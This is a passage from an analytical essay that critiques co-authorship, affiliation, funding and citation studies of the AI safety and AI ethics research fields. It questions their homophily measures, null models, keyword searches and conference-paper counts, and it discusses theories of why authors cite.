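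The labels are a more serious problem. Under the published rule, a safety author has only safety papers and an ethics author has only ethics papers, so the two can't have written a paper together. The link between Cho and Diaz could not exist, and homophily between the two groups would be 100% by definition. But the published percentages imply that 17% of the links join a safety author to an ethics author, so the study must have used some other rule, perhaps one that assigns authors with both kinds of paper to the side they lean towards.

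Such a rule would still inflate homophily, because co-authors share at least one paper, which helps determine both of their labels. In a simple example, authors have no preference for working with their own side, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and each author has three papers and is labelled by the majority. If two authors share one paper and it is about safety, each is labelled a safety author unless both of their other papers are about ethics, so each has a 3/4 chance of that label. The chance that their labels match is (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%. If they share two of their three papers, it is 75%.

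Shuffling authors' labels gives a baseline of about 50% in the same example, which is too low. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then work out the authors' labels from them again. The real network might well still be above chance, but by less than the gap between 83% and 51%.

Large teams also have a strong effect on the network. A paper with three authors adds three links and a paper with twenty adds 190, if every author has another paper in the corpus. A few big projects, each on one side of the divide, could therefore raise homophily even if most researchers behaved as before.

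### How few people connect the two fields

Roytburg and Miller argue that a small elite holds safety and ethics together. They measured how many of the shortest paths between the two fields pass through the authors with the most co-authors:

| Share of safety–ethics paths | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
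| Through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing 200 well-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 1%, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. With the field labels shuffled, the figure is still 52.9%, because most shortest paths in this network go through the same few dozen people whether or not they cross between the fields. The divide between the fields adds only about five percentage points, a small but statistically significant difference.

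The gap from the rewired network is larger, at about 20 points, but less relevant. Rewiring breaks up the tight groups that form when several people write a paper together, so it produces a network unlike any real scientific community. Label shuffling keeps those groups, so it is the better test of whether the boundary between safety and ethics matters.

Dependence on a few people is also common in science. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman built co-authorship networks from four databases of papers published between 1995 and 1999. In the physics network, on average 64% of the shortest paths from other scientists to a given scientist went through one of that scientist's collaborators, and 98% went through the top ten. Newman called this "funneling", a term he took from Steven Strogatz.

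Roytburg and Miller also say that the connections between the fields are unusually fragile. When they removed 100 of the best-connected authors, the share of paths going through the top 1% fell to zero, but it did so in both null models too. This is bound to happen if the top 1% is a fixed list, because nobody on the list is left. The figures for the top 5% don't support the claim either. After 200 removals, that share had dropped by 37 points in the real network, less than in the networks with shuffled labels (39 points) or rewired links (59 points).

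The paper's abstract gives this result differently, with 5% of papers accounting for more than 85% of the bridging connections. That version seems to come from a table that refers to 5% of authors, not papers.

### Reaching the other field in five hops

The last measure is how many pairs of authors a given number of hops can connect:

| Pairs of authors | Three hops | Five hops | Seven hops |
|---|---|---|---|
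| Safety and safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Ethics and ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| Safety and ethics | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

Within five hops, 16.9% of cross-group pairs are connected, whereas Roytburg and Miller would expect 21.5% if the group labels were random. They conclude that something in the network's structure impedes collaboration between the fields. However, pairs of ethics authors are connected even less often than cross-group pairs (15.0%). The pattern looks more like a well-connected safety community beside a looser ethics community than like two closed camps. Within seven hops, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average within-group pair is only one percentage point and no longer statistically significant.

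The expected figure of 21.5% is probably too high as well. If someone shuffled the labels only among the 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors, the expected share would be the average of the three five-hop figures, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind:

$$0.304 \times 23.6\% + 0.495 \times 16.9\% + 0.201 \times 15.0\% \approx 18.6\%$$

The higher figure is presumably due to the shuffle also giving safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who tend to have more papers, and so more co-authors and shorter paths to everyone else. Compared with 18.6%, the shortfall is 1.7 points instead of 4.6.

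After these corrections, the network still shows some separation between safety and ethics, but it is much weaker evidence of a schism than it appears from its headline numbers. The remaining separation is consistent with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that most papers in each field never refer to the other field, although the two share many subjects.

### The 200-paper network

The Columbia students presented their networks on LessWrong in 2026 and asked readers to check the list of papers they had used. They chose the papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. They began with landmark papers and added others they found through X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and searches for prominent researchers. They then compared their list with four reading lists: LessWrong's best posts on AI safety, recommendations from a Berkeley research centre, a Harvard syllabus, and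 the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. The 200 papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

Over 95% of the authors belong to a single component, meaning that a chain of co-authors connects any two people in it. The students take this to show that the community is densely connected, but the share is only a little higher than usual. The largest component contained 80% to 90% of the authors in most of the networks that Newman studied, and about 93% in biomedicine. Adding papers by searching for prominent researchers also favours people who are already connected to the rest.

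When the students linked institutions instead of people, elite universities were the most central. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had produced the most papers but ranked much lower. On the students' measure, eigenvector centrality, an institution scores higher when the institutions it is linked to are themselves well connected, so a company whose staff mostly write papers with each other will score badly however many papers it publishes. The students describe the companies as surprisingly insular and the whole field as a "trading zone", in which universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money and computing power while staying independent.

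They also found that people with more than one affiliation connect much of the network. Fewer than 10% of authors have several affiliations across their papers, but this group makes up over 60% of the authors above the 75th percentile for betweenness, which is the number of shortest paths that run through a person. Most people in the group moved between universities and industry in mid-career.

Part of this pattern arises because high betweenness and several affiliations both require several papers. A paper's co-authors are all directly linked to each other, so someone with only one paper can't lie on a shortest path between other people and has a betweenness of zero. Someone with one paper also has little opportunity to show a change of employer. Comparing people with the same number of papers would show whether moving between sectors matters in itself.

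### How much a shared paper should count

A link between a paper's only two authors probably means more than a link between two of a hundred. Newman gives the extreme example of a physics paper with 1,000 authors, which links 499,500 pairs of people, many of whom will never have met. He weighted each link by 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of authors on the paper, and added the weights when two people had written several papers together.

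The Columbia students say they used Newman's weighting, but their formula is 1/√(*n* − 1), which reduces the weight of large papers much less:

| Authors on the paper | Students' weight per link | Newman's weight per link | Total per author, students | Total per author, Newman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 3 | 1 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 |

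Newman's formula gives every author a total weight of 1 from each paper, as if they divided their time equally among their co-authors. The square root gives each author of a 101-author paper a total of 10, while each author of a two-author paper still gets 1. In total, the larger paper adds 505 times as much weight to the network as the two-author paper. The square root therefore gives large teams far more influence than Newman's formula does, which may be reasonable, since large projects do bring people together.

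For each paper shared by two institutions, the students used a weight of ln(1 + *ab*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of authors from each institution. They assume that a collaboration is stronger when more people on each side take part. A ten-author paper has a weight of ln 26, or about 3.3, if its authors are split evenly between two institutions, and ln 10, or about 2.3, if they are split nine to one.

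### A near-zero score that can hide insular groups

The students support the idea of a trading zone with a nominal assortativity of 0.087. This measure corrects homophily for chance:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i e_{ii} - \sum_i a_i^2}{1 - \sum_i a_i^2}$$

Here *e_ii* is the share of links inside group *i*, and *a_i* is the share of link ends that belong to it. A value of 1 means all links stay within groups, and 0 means groups mix as they would by chance. For comparison, the percentages for safety and ethics authors in *Mind the Gap!* imply a value of about 0.66. The students take 0.087 as a sign that collaboration between different types of institution may hold the field together.

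An assortativity value near zero can also come from groups that don't mix freely. In *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, Karimi and Oliveira (2022) simulated networks in which people had a strong tendency to link within their own group. As they made one group smaller, the assortativity fell from 0.6 towards 0, although the tendency stayed the same. They found the same problem in data from the programming site GitHub, where women made up 6% of the network. Assortativity by gender was 0.04, but it rose to about 0.15 after they adjusted for group sizes.

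The measure also gives a single number for all groups, so opposite tendencies can cancel out. If one group strongly prefers its own members and the other equally strongly prefers outsiders, the result is zero. This could easily be happening in AI safety, since the students describe the companies as insular and the universities as well connected to others. Separate figures for companies, universities and non-profits would be more useful than an average of 0.087.

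### Objections from LessWrong readers

One commenter thought that 200 papers was far too few. He listed fellowship programmes and non-profits that publish lists of their papers, and estimated that adding those papers would bring the total to between 400 and 500. He also suspected that universities looked central partly because fellowship programmes borrow mentors from them. The students agreed that a larger corpus would be an important check and said they planned to try one. They had avoided choosing papers by keyword because they feared it would distort the picture of a fragmented field. The false positives in Roytburg and Miller's search make that a reasonable worry. The students also accepted that fellows might list their university instead of the programme, and promised to look into it.

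Another commenter, josh l, objected to how the students had chosen the papers. Their corpus represents what LessWrong, the Berkeley centre, Hendrycks and the Harvard syllabus treat as canon, and he wanted them to say so because it shapes the conclusions. He pointed out that about 5,000 papers cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" alone, and said these would form a very different population even after strict filtering. The students replied that every hand-picked sample reflects opinions, and asked which other people or institutions would balance theirs.

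The objection about the canon is more damaging, because a larger corpus drawn from the same circles would make the numbers more precise but leave the bias in place. Anyone who used these 200 papers to study the forums' influence would be relying on a list that forum users helped choose. That list is unlikely to include work by a robotics researcher who studies safety but is unknown on LessWrong, so the network can't show how isolated such researchers are.

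The students also did not compare AI safety with another field, though they had considered a different area of computer science, an unrelated technology such as blockchain, and research on making AI more capable. Without a comparison, it is hard to know whether dependence on a few people who change jobs is specific to AI safety or typical of any field with a large industry.

### Why both teams chose co-authors over citations

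josh l also suggested adding citations. The students said they had seriously considered it but couldn't find a convincing way to do it. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints it is difficult to correct for this. A citation can also be praise, criticism or a formality, while co-authorship is a public statement that people worked together. They added that they wanted to study collaboration, not influence.

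Roytburg and Miller give similar reasons. They regard co-authorship as the most direct sign that people have fully engaged with each other's research, and citations as a noisy sign of what someone took from a paper. They also list the direction of citations among the difficulties. Direction may complicate a study of how separate two communities are, but it is essential for determining whether machine-learning papers draw on forum posts. A co-authorship link has no direction, so it can't show which person brought the idea.

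It is also easier to tell praise from criticism than it was a few years ago, because language models can read the text around a reference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did this for whole papers. They found that 5.5% of ethics papers that refer to safety research reject its framing outright, while 0.9% of safety papers that refer to ethics research reject the ethics framing. A co-authorship network can't show this, because people who reject each other's approach rarely write papers together.

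Co-authorship also misses connections between people who know each other's work well but have never published together. Newman traced the shortest co-authorship path between Duncan Watts and Albert-László Barabási, who both studied social networks and knew each other and each other's work well. The path ran through several other people, and one link came from a physics paper on spin glasses. If Watts had taken an idea from Barabási, it would be unlikely to have followed that path. Co-authorship data could easily be misleading in the same way about a machine-learning researcher who reads the Alignment Forum every week but writes papers only with immediate colleagues.

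Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this limit, writing that they measured social and institutional separation and not necessarily a lack of intellectual exchange. But they go further and suggest, based on the two fields' overlap in subject, that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. They didn't measure whether the two sides read each other, so they can't rule out an intellectual barrier.

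### Growth in papers, but no trend in the networks

Neither team reports how co-authorship has changed since 2020. *Mind the Gap!* charts only the number of papers by year, divided into safety, ethics and both. The totals were 510 in 2020, 667 in 2021, 938 in 2022, 1,181 in 2023 and 1,871 in 2024. The 2025 total of 1,275 leaves out NeurIPS and ICML, whose papers were not yet in the database. The figures for homophily, bridges and reachability combine the six years.

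Combining years can hide movement between the fields. Someone who wrote about fairness in 2020 and jailbreaking in 2025 may have changed subject, but in the combined network they are a mixed author who connects the two sides. The Columbia students combined eleven years, half of them before 2020. In their network, a person who left a university for a company in 2019 links the two institutions even if nobody from one has worked with anyone from the other since.

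The two studies don't make a before-and-after comparison either, because their periods overlap and they divide researchers in different ways. Their findings don't conflict, since safety authors could be fairly separate from ethics authors while universities, companies and non-profits work closely together on safety.

Roytburg and Miller have published their code and data, so someone could build a separate network for each two-year period. The periods should be equally long, because a longer one gives people more time to find new co-authors and makes any network look better connected. Each period would also need its own null model, because changes in group size can look like changes in behaviour. Karimi and Oliveira found this in the co-authorship network of computer scientists, where assortativity by gender was higher in 2010 than in 1980. Women's share had almost doubled, from 11% to 21%,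 while adjusted assortativity had stayed at about 0.15. Anyone building the networks would first have to add the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML. Without them, the specialist ethics conferences make up too large a share of the final period, and safety research could seem to be shrinking.

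## Safety papers, affiliations and funders counted over time

The most detailed record of affiliations and funders in AI safety comes from the AI Safety Research Tracker, the project behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. It covers the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have accepted since 2019, so it shows how fast safety research has grown at these conferences.

### Labelling the conference papers

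The Tracker's team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort every paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class covers work on frontier AI systems and misalignment. The model then assigned each safety paper one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to the paper.

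| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Accepted papers more than quadrupled over the period, while safety papers increased 111-fold. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 91% date from 2024 or later, so any total for the whole period mostly reflects the last three years.

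*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found nearly the same growth as the Tracker in 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, compared with 0.7% and 6.1% in the Tracker. This is only a partial check, because 59% of Silva's papers come from the same three conferences the Tracker covers. Both projects also define safety in terms of highly capable systems, and Silva calls the definitions the study's main design decision.

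That definition makes the early numbers very low. Toner and Acharya found more than 4,000 papers up to 2021 in a single cluster on adversarial examples, but the Tracker lists only nine safety papers of any kind for 2019. Most of the early work on fooling image classifiers presumably went into the class that includes reliability. Part of the growth could therefore come from researchers applying similar methods to newer models.

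Small labelling errors also matter much more in the early years. If the model wrongly labelled 0.2% of other papers as safety (an invented rate, since the team gives no measured one), about five of the nine safety papers counted in 2019 would be false matches, compared with about 22 of the 999 in 2026. Such errors are far too small to explain the rise, but they could substantially change the "25-fold" figure because it depends on the nine papers from 2019.

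### From adversarial robustness to interpretability

Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Over all eight years, interpretability had the most papers (657), followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286), safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164). Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check.

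Adversarial robustness's early lead is based on few papers, since only 105 safety papers date from 2020 to 2022. Some of its later decline could also come from how papers are categorized, because an attack on a language model may count as red-teaming even though the method descends from adversarial examples. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together have 584 papers, nearly as many as interpretability.

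Several subjects that forum users discuss at length hardly appear at the conferences. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents that MIRI pursued, has 27 papers. AI control, which aims to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its developers, has nine, and strategy and forecasting have eight. The model that classified the papers could give each only one subject, so some control work is probably counted under monitoring or safeguards. Even so, the safety subjects that have grown at the conferences mostly fit the usual form of a machine-learning paper, with a method, an experiment and a benchmark.

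### Who stands behind the papers

The Tracker's team searched the first pages and acknowledgements of the safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available text had a confirmed connection to a listed organisation, programme or funder.

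The team gives exact numbers for 2019 and 2026 and only charts the years between. Subtracting the two known years from the total gives a rough figure for the rest:

| Period | Safety papers with available text | With a tracked organisation or funder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 2020–2025 | about 1,320 | about 445 | about a third |
| 2026 | 954 | 150 | 16% |

Nine papers are too few to establish a trend. Moving one paper between the two groups changes the 2019 share by 11 percentage points. If the nine papers are a random sample of that period's work, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying share is 21% to 86%, so the fall to 16% could be anywhere from about 5 to about 70 percentage points. The classifier may also be more likely to identify papers that use the safety organisations' vocabulary, which would raise the tracked share in a year with so few papers.

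The middle row is better evidence of a decline. Most of its papers (84%) are from 2024 and 2025. Even if every safety paper from 2020 to 2023 had a tracked connection, the share for 2024 and 2025 would still be about 21%. The team describes the tracked share as "slightly shrinking", but these figures suggest that it dropped considerably in 2026. Comparing only ICLR and ICML across all years would show whether the absence of NeurIPS contributed to the drop.

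The 16% is a lower bound on connections to the listed organisations. The team estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations, partly because authors sometimes thank a mentor deep in an appendix. Correcting for that would raise the count from 150 to about 167. Another 45 ICML 2026 papers could not be matched to a text because their titles had changed. If all of them also had a tracked connection, the share would be about 21%, so these gaps alone can't bring 2026 back up to a third.

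A more serious problem is that the result depends on which organisations are on the list. The genealogy database discussed below records 24 new safety organisations in 2024 alone, and a list that omits some of them will make the newest papers look more independent than they are. Lists also differ in what they count as a safety organisation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected safety papers using a list that includes Google Research and Meta. Adding two such large companies to the Tracker's list, and so counting all their papers, could raise the 2026 share a good deal.

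A paper with a tracked affiliation also isn't necessarily connected to LessWrong. When the team assigned each paper to the organisation that appeared to have led it, the top three were MATS, a training programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors (48 papers), the Montreal AI institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Mila ranks this high partly because the team used a looser rule for organisations that aren't companies. When any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Many people at these companies and at Mila have little to do with the forums, and someone at an untracked university may post on them every week.

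### How far acknowledgements follow the money

About 120 of the safety papers credit Open Philanthropy, far more than any other philanthropic funder. Ten credit the Long-Term Future Fund and eight credit the Future of Life Institute. The papers crediting Open Philanthropy make up about 5% of all the safety papers with available text, or a fifth of those with a tracked connection.

Authors might not thank a donor whose money reached them through an employer. The genealogy database records Open Philanthropy grants of $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022 to Redwood Research, a safety organisation whose staff could write a paper without naming the donor. It also records $144 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and only $6.4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Yet Open Philanthropy is the only philanthropic funder with anywhere near 120 acknowledgements. Unless the Tracker's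 list left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund, acknowledgements are a poor guide to how much each donor gave.

Open Philanthropy also committed $55 million to found CSET, which built the Map of Science, so the same donor has paid for safety research and for one of the main attempts to measure it. The Tracker received a small grant from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. These funding ties show how few of the people counting the field are outside it, though they don't make either project's numbers wrong.

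Missing acknowledgements are common across machine learning. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences, using funders that Scopus extracted mainly from acknowledgements. For 2018 to 2022, they found no funder for 53% of the papers at the two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML. They treat their count of funded papers as a lower bound. A safety paper with no recorded funder is therefore ordinary, and many such papers may have had outside funding.

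### The genealogy database

A genealogy of AI safety published on LessWrong in 2026 covers a longer period, from 2005 to June 2026. Its author recorded 323 events involving 129 people, organisations and other actors. An event can be an organisation's founding, closure or change of focus, a publication, a grant, an investment or a public statement. The author gave each event a year, an actor, a research direction, a source and a confidence rating.

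The database sorts events into categories but, despite its name, does not record which events grew out of others. Its flow charts connect the categories. For example, a company's 2022 publication on interpretability adds to a band running from that period to "industry" and then to "technical safety". The funding charts run from funders to research directions because the database has no separate field for grant recipients. The charts do not show that any later paper drew on an earlier one, so the author's claims that one direction grew out of another are interpretations, as the author acknowledges.

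In the best-known result, foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. The first period has only nine events, six of them on foundations and strategy. The last has 82, excluding grants and investments, and about five are on foundations and strategy. Recorded events of this kind therefore became more frequent even though their share fell, going from six in nine years to about five in two and a half years.

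How the author collected events also favours this result. Every event recorded up to 2012 is the founding of an organisation, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI in 2005, although researchers were already publishing papers on how robots could learn from people. Adding nine technical papers to the first period would cut the share of foundations and strategy from 67% to 33%. The author searched recent years much more thoroughly, taking research milestones from a LessWrong review of technical safety and new organisations from an EA Forum analysis.

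The categories add to the problem because similar research can change category as its methods become more practical. The author counts value learning, the study of how a machine could learn what people want, under foundations and strategy, and describes it as having been absorbed into mainstream work. But the author puts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, under technical safety.

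The field probably shifted towards experimental work. The Tracker's conference papers are consistent with this, although conferences that favour experiments would include little philosophy in any year. But the database can't establish that the field began as philosophy, because its author started with philosophical institutes and recorded almost nothing else from the early years.

The author searched arXiv titles and abstracts for terms such as "RLHF", "reward models" and "preference optimization". The number of matches rose about 71-fold, from 25 in 2021 to 43 in 2022, 275 in 2023, 1,010 in 2024 and 1,777 in 2025. Matches for a broader set of safety phrases, counting each paper once, rose about 11-fold over the same years, from 351 to 3,813. The author concludes that RLHF "won" and stopped being a separate safety subject.

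The choice of search terms again accounts for some of the growth. The term DPO refers to a method that researchers introduced in 2023, so it could find almost no earlier papers. In another search, the count fell severalfold when the author removed the bare word "interpretability". RLHF did become more widely used, but someone who uses it to improve a model's answers to maths problems may have no interest in safety, and a keyword count can't show where that person learned the method.

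### The citation weight of five companies

Unlike the Tracker and the genealogy, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) measures which organisations other researchers cite. It covers five companies and six American universities. Strauss, Moure and colleagues at the Social Science Research Council, a non-profit, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They then used a keyword search, followed by a language model, to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability.

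They divided each paper among institutions according to its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company receives half a paper and half of its citations. For all generative AI research, not only safety, this gives:

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
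| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. On safety and reliability, they contributed the equivalent of 255 papers, compared with 438 from the universities, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. After Strauss and colleagues accounted for subject, company papers had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%. This citation advantage could reflect better research, famous products, more computing power or attention from company announcements.

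Citation totals depend heavily on a few papers. The dataset is missing about 13,000 citations of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. That is more than Anthropic's total for all its research. Including these citations would raise OpenAI's total by almost three quarters.

The data collection also favours the companies. Strauss and colleagues added papers and research blog posts from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites, because OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, but they didn't search university websites in the same way. The comparison covers only eleven hand-picked institutions, so it can't show how concentrated the whole field is. In ETO's 2025 update, which uses a broader definition of safety, Carnegie Mellon ranked first for highly cited articles.

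They report surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and the universities. The Tracker suggests there is more, since Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 safety papers but led only 42. Most of the difference could come from universities outside the six and from papers published after March 2025.

Strauss and colleagues write that alignment and evaluation research both grew out of the philosophy of existential risk, which spread into companies and then universities. They don't test this with their data, but cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's Sequences as support, giving a LessWrong address for the Sequences. A search for forum references would therefore count their paper, even though they cite the Sequences to criticise that philosophy's influence.

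### Independence or spread

In 2026, 804 of the 954 safety papers had no link to a tracked organisation or funder. One interpretation is that safety research no longer depends on the network that promoted it, and that most of these researchers would presumably continue if the network lost its funding. Language models became products used by hundreds of millions of people, which gave researchers ordinary reasons to study how the models fail. The subjects that grew most come from machine learning and computer security, while agent foundations and strategy stayed very small. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, as machine-learning research usually does.

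The other interpretation is that the network's ideas have spread beyond the people it employs. That would also reduce its share of the papers, because the outsiders it persuades to work on its problems would soon outnumber its own researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI are heavily cited, which suggests that many outsiders read at least some of their work. Alignment researchers did much to define the problem of scalable oversight, which has 164 papers, and a newcomer who takes it up may rely on their ideas without receiving their money.

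The affiliation data favour independence in employment and direct funding, even allowing for the missed connections. They don't favour either account of where the ideas came from, because the share of tracked papers should fall if either is true. More years of the same data therefore won't help much in choosing between them.

The papers' references could help show whose work each group reads. Gnewuch and Ruas linked funders to reference lists using about 1.8 million citations from AI papers. They found that industry-funded papers cite other industry-funded papers slightly more than work with other kinds of funding. The Tracker's team suggests checking whether papers from tracked organisations cite independent ones. That would show whether researchers in the old network read newcomers' work, but the dispute is mainly about whether newcomers read theirs.

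For newcomers' papers from 2026, a simple measure would be

$$R = \frac{\text{share of their references to earlier safety papers that go to tracked papers}}{\text{tracked papers' share of those earlier safety papers}}$$

Tracked papers make up about 34% of the Tracker's safety papers from 2019 to 2025. If tracked papers also received 34% of the newcomers' references to those safety papers, *R* would be 1, and the newcomers would show no preference for the old network. If tracked papers received 68%, *R* would be 2. Older papers have had more time to become known, so a proper calculation would compare papers of the same age.

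A high *R* could still be due to fame, since company papers in the study by Strauss and colleagues average 3.5 times as many citations as university papers. Calculating *R* for machine-learning papers outside safety would provide a baseline. If *R* is at least as high there, newcomers' preference for tracked papers probably isn't specific to safety. It would also make sense to calculate *R* separately for the large companies and for the non-profits and training programmes, which are closer to the forums.

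How much influence a citation shows also depends on its purpose. Someone who cites a tracked organisation's paper to define the problem has adopted more of that organisation's thinking than someone who cites OpenAI's instruction-following paper as a standard tool for explaining how a model was trained.

It would be more direct to compare researchers' reference lists from before and after they entered safety. This would show whether someone who now studies attacks on language models still draws mainly on computer security research, or has begun to cite alignment papers and forum posts as the reason for the work. Red-teaming may well be closer to security research and scalable oversight closer to the old network, so a single average for all 804 papers could hide the difference.

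## What citation patterns can show about intellectual dependence

Comparing researchers' reference lists from before and after they entered AI safety would be informative only if references reflect what shaped their work. Sociologists and information scientists have argued about this since the 1960s. Authors may cite work because it influenced them or because they want to impress reviewers, and often for both reasons.

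### Paying a debt or making a case

In his foreword to Garfield's *Citation Indexing* (1979), the sociologist Robert K. Merton described citation as the repayment of a debt. He pointed out that scientists can establish a claim to an idea only by publishing it, which gives it away. In return they get recognition when people who use the idea openly cite it. Merton thought this was the only way to repay the debt, and he took the moral and sometimes legal penalties for plagiarism as a sign of how seriously scientists treat the obligation.

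On this view, an author who takes an idea from a LessWrong post should cite the post, peer-reviewed or not. A paper that cites no posts would then probably contain few ideas from the forums.

Nigel Gilbert gave a less flattering account in his 1977 article "Referencing as Persuasion". He argues, in passages quoted in Nicolaisen's review of theories of citing, *Citation Analysis*, that authors pick references their readers will regard as important and correct. They may cite a mistaken paper to challenge it, but they avoid trivial ones. They may also cite a respected paper for its prestige, even if it has little to do with their own work. If he is right, a machine-learning author might leave out a forum post that helped, because it is unlikely to impress reviewers.

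Most of the tests Nicolaisen describes go against the persuasion view. Howard White found that authors cite people at every level of reputation and, if anything, slightly favour lesser-known ones. Henk Moed and Eugene Garfield studied articles in four scientific fields and found that shorter reference lists had a smaller share of authoritative works. Authors who cited mainly to borrow authority would presumably keep the authoritative references and drop others.

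However, these tests use only references that authors included, so they can't detect a forum post that someone left out because it looked unprofessional. They are good evidence against wholesale name-dropping, but much weaker evidence that authors treat informal sources fairly. Moed and Garfield's method would be worth applying to forum references. If forum references are the first to disappear when reference lists are short, authors probably regard them as dispensable or hard to defend.

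The two views are also more compatible than they look, because a researcher can honestly build a case by citing whatever convinced them. Terrence Brooks asked 26 researchers at the University of Iowa to rate seven possible motives for each of about 900 references in their recent articles. Around 70% of the references had more than one motive. Persuasion was the most common, and giving credit was the least important. White objected that the researchers almost certainly understood "persuasiveness" as building a case, not as manipulation.

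### Influence that never reaches the reference list

In *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986), Michael and Barbara MacRoberts measured how much of the influence on a paper appears in its references, and concluded that "very little" does. According to Nicolaisen, they chose 15 papers at random from the history of genetics, a subject they said they knew well, and worked out which references each paper would need to cover the influences they could see in it. Together, the papers needed at least 719 references and had 216, or 30%. Coverage in individual papers ranged from zero, for a paper with no references, to 64%.

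The 30% figure is a share of influences, not of papers, so it should not be used to correct a count of papers that cite forum posts. For example, if 40 machine-learning papers cited forum posts, it would be a mistake to divide by 0.3 and conclude that about 133 should have. The figure also rests on two people's judgement of 15 papers. The MacRobertses later said it was typical of the other fields they knew, such as botany and psychology, but these did not include machine learning.

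Gaps in individual reference lists even out in a large sample, as many citation analysts expect, only if authors leave out every kind of source at about the same rate. Suppose that 200 papers each owe an idea to a forum post and another 200 each owe one to a conference paper, but that authors cite the post 15% of the time and the conference paper 60% of the time. The counts would be 30 and 120, so conference papers would look four times as influential as posts even though the two were equally influential. With ten times as many papers, the counts would be 300 and 1,200, and the false fourfold difference would remain.

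Researchers probably leave out forum posts more often than papers, if only because they can often cite a preprint instead. Informal sources were under-cited long before the web. Cronin's *The Role and Significance of Citations in Scientific Communication* (1984) described a two-tier system in which scientists hear about new findings through informal networks and use journals as an archive of vetted work. Forums do much of the same job as those networks, but unlike conversations in a corridor, their posts are public and dated, so it is at least possible to check what was on them before a paper came out.

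References can also exaggerate influence, because authors copy them from each other. Nicolaisen recounts how Broadus found that a 1975 sociobiology textbook got one word wrong in the title of a 1964 article. Of 148 later papers that cited both works, 23% repeated the mistake. Their authors had probably copied the reference from the book, and some may never have opened the article. *Mind the Gap!* lists "Alignment Forum" as the author of a post, and repeats of that error might also help to trace copying, although other people could easily make it on their own.

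### How an idea loses its source

An idea can also become so familiar that people stop citing its source, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". He quotes the biologist Joshua Lederberg: "The work that everybody knows... is hardly cited at all!" Writers who know the source assume that their readers know it too and don't want to insult them with a reference. Later researchers learn the idea from these papers and tend to credit whoever introduced them to it. After several rounds of this, the original source may no longer be cited, even though more people than ever use the idea.

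Merton expected the deepest influences, such as a theoretical framework and its basic assumptions, to be the least visible in citations. If Ahmed and colleagues are right that AI safety rests on ideas from effective altruism and the study of existential risk, reference lists would not show this kind of influence.

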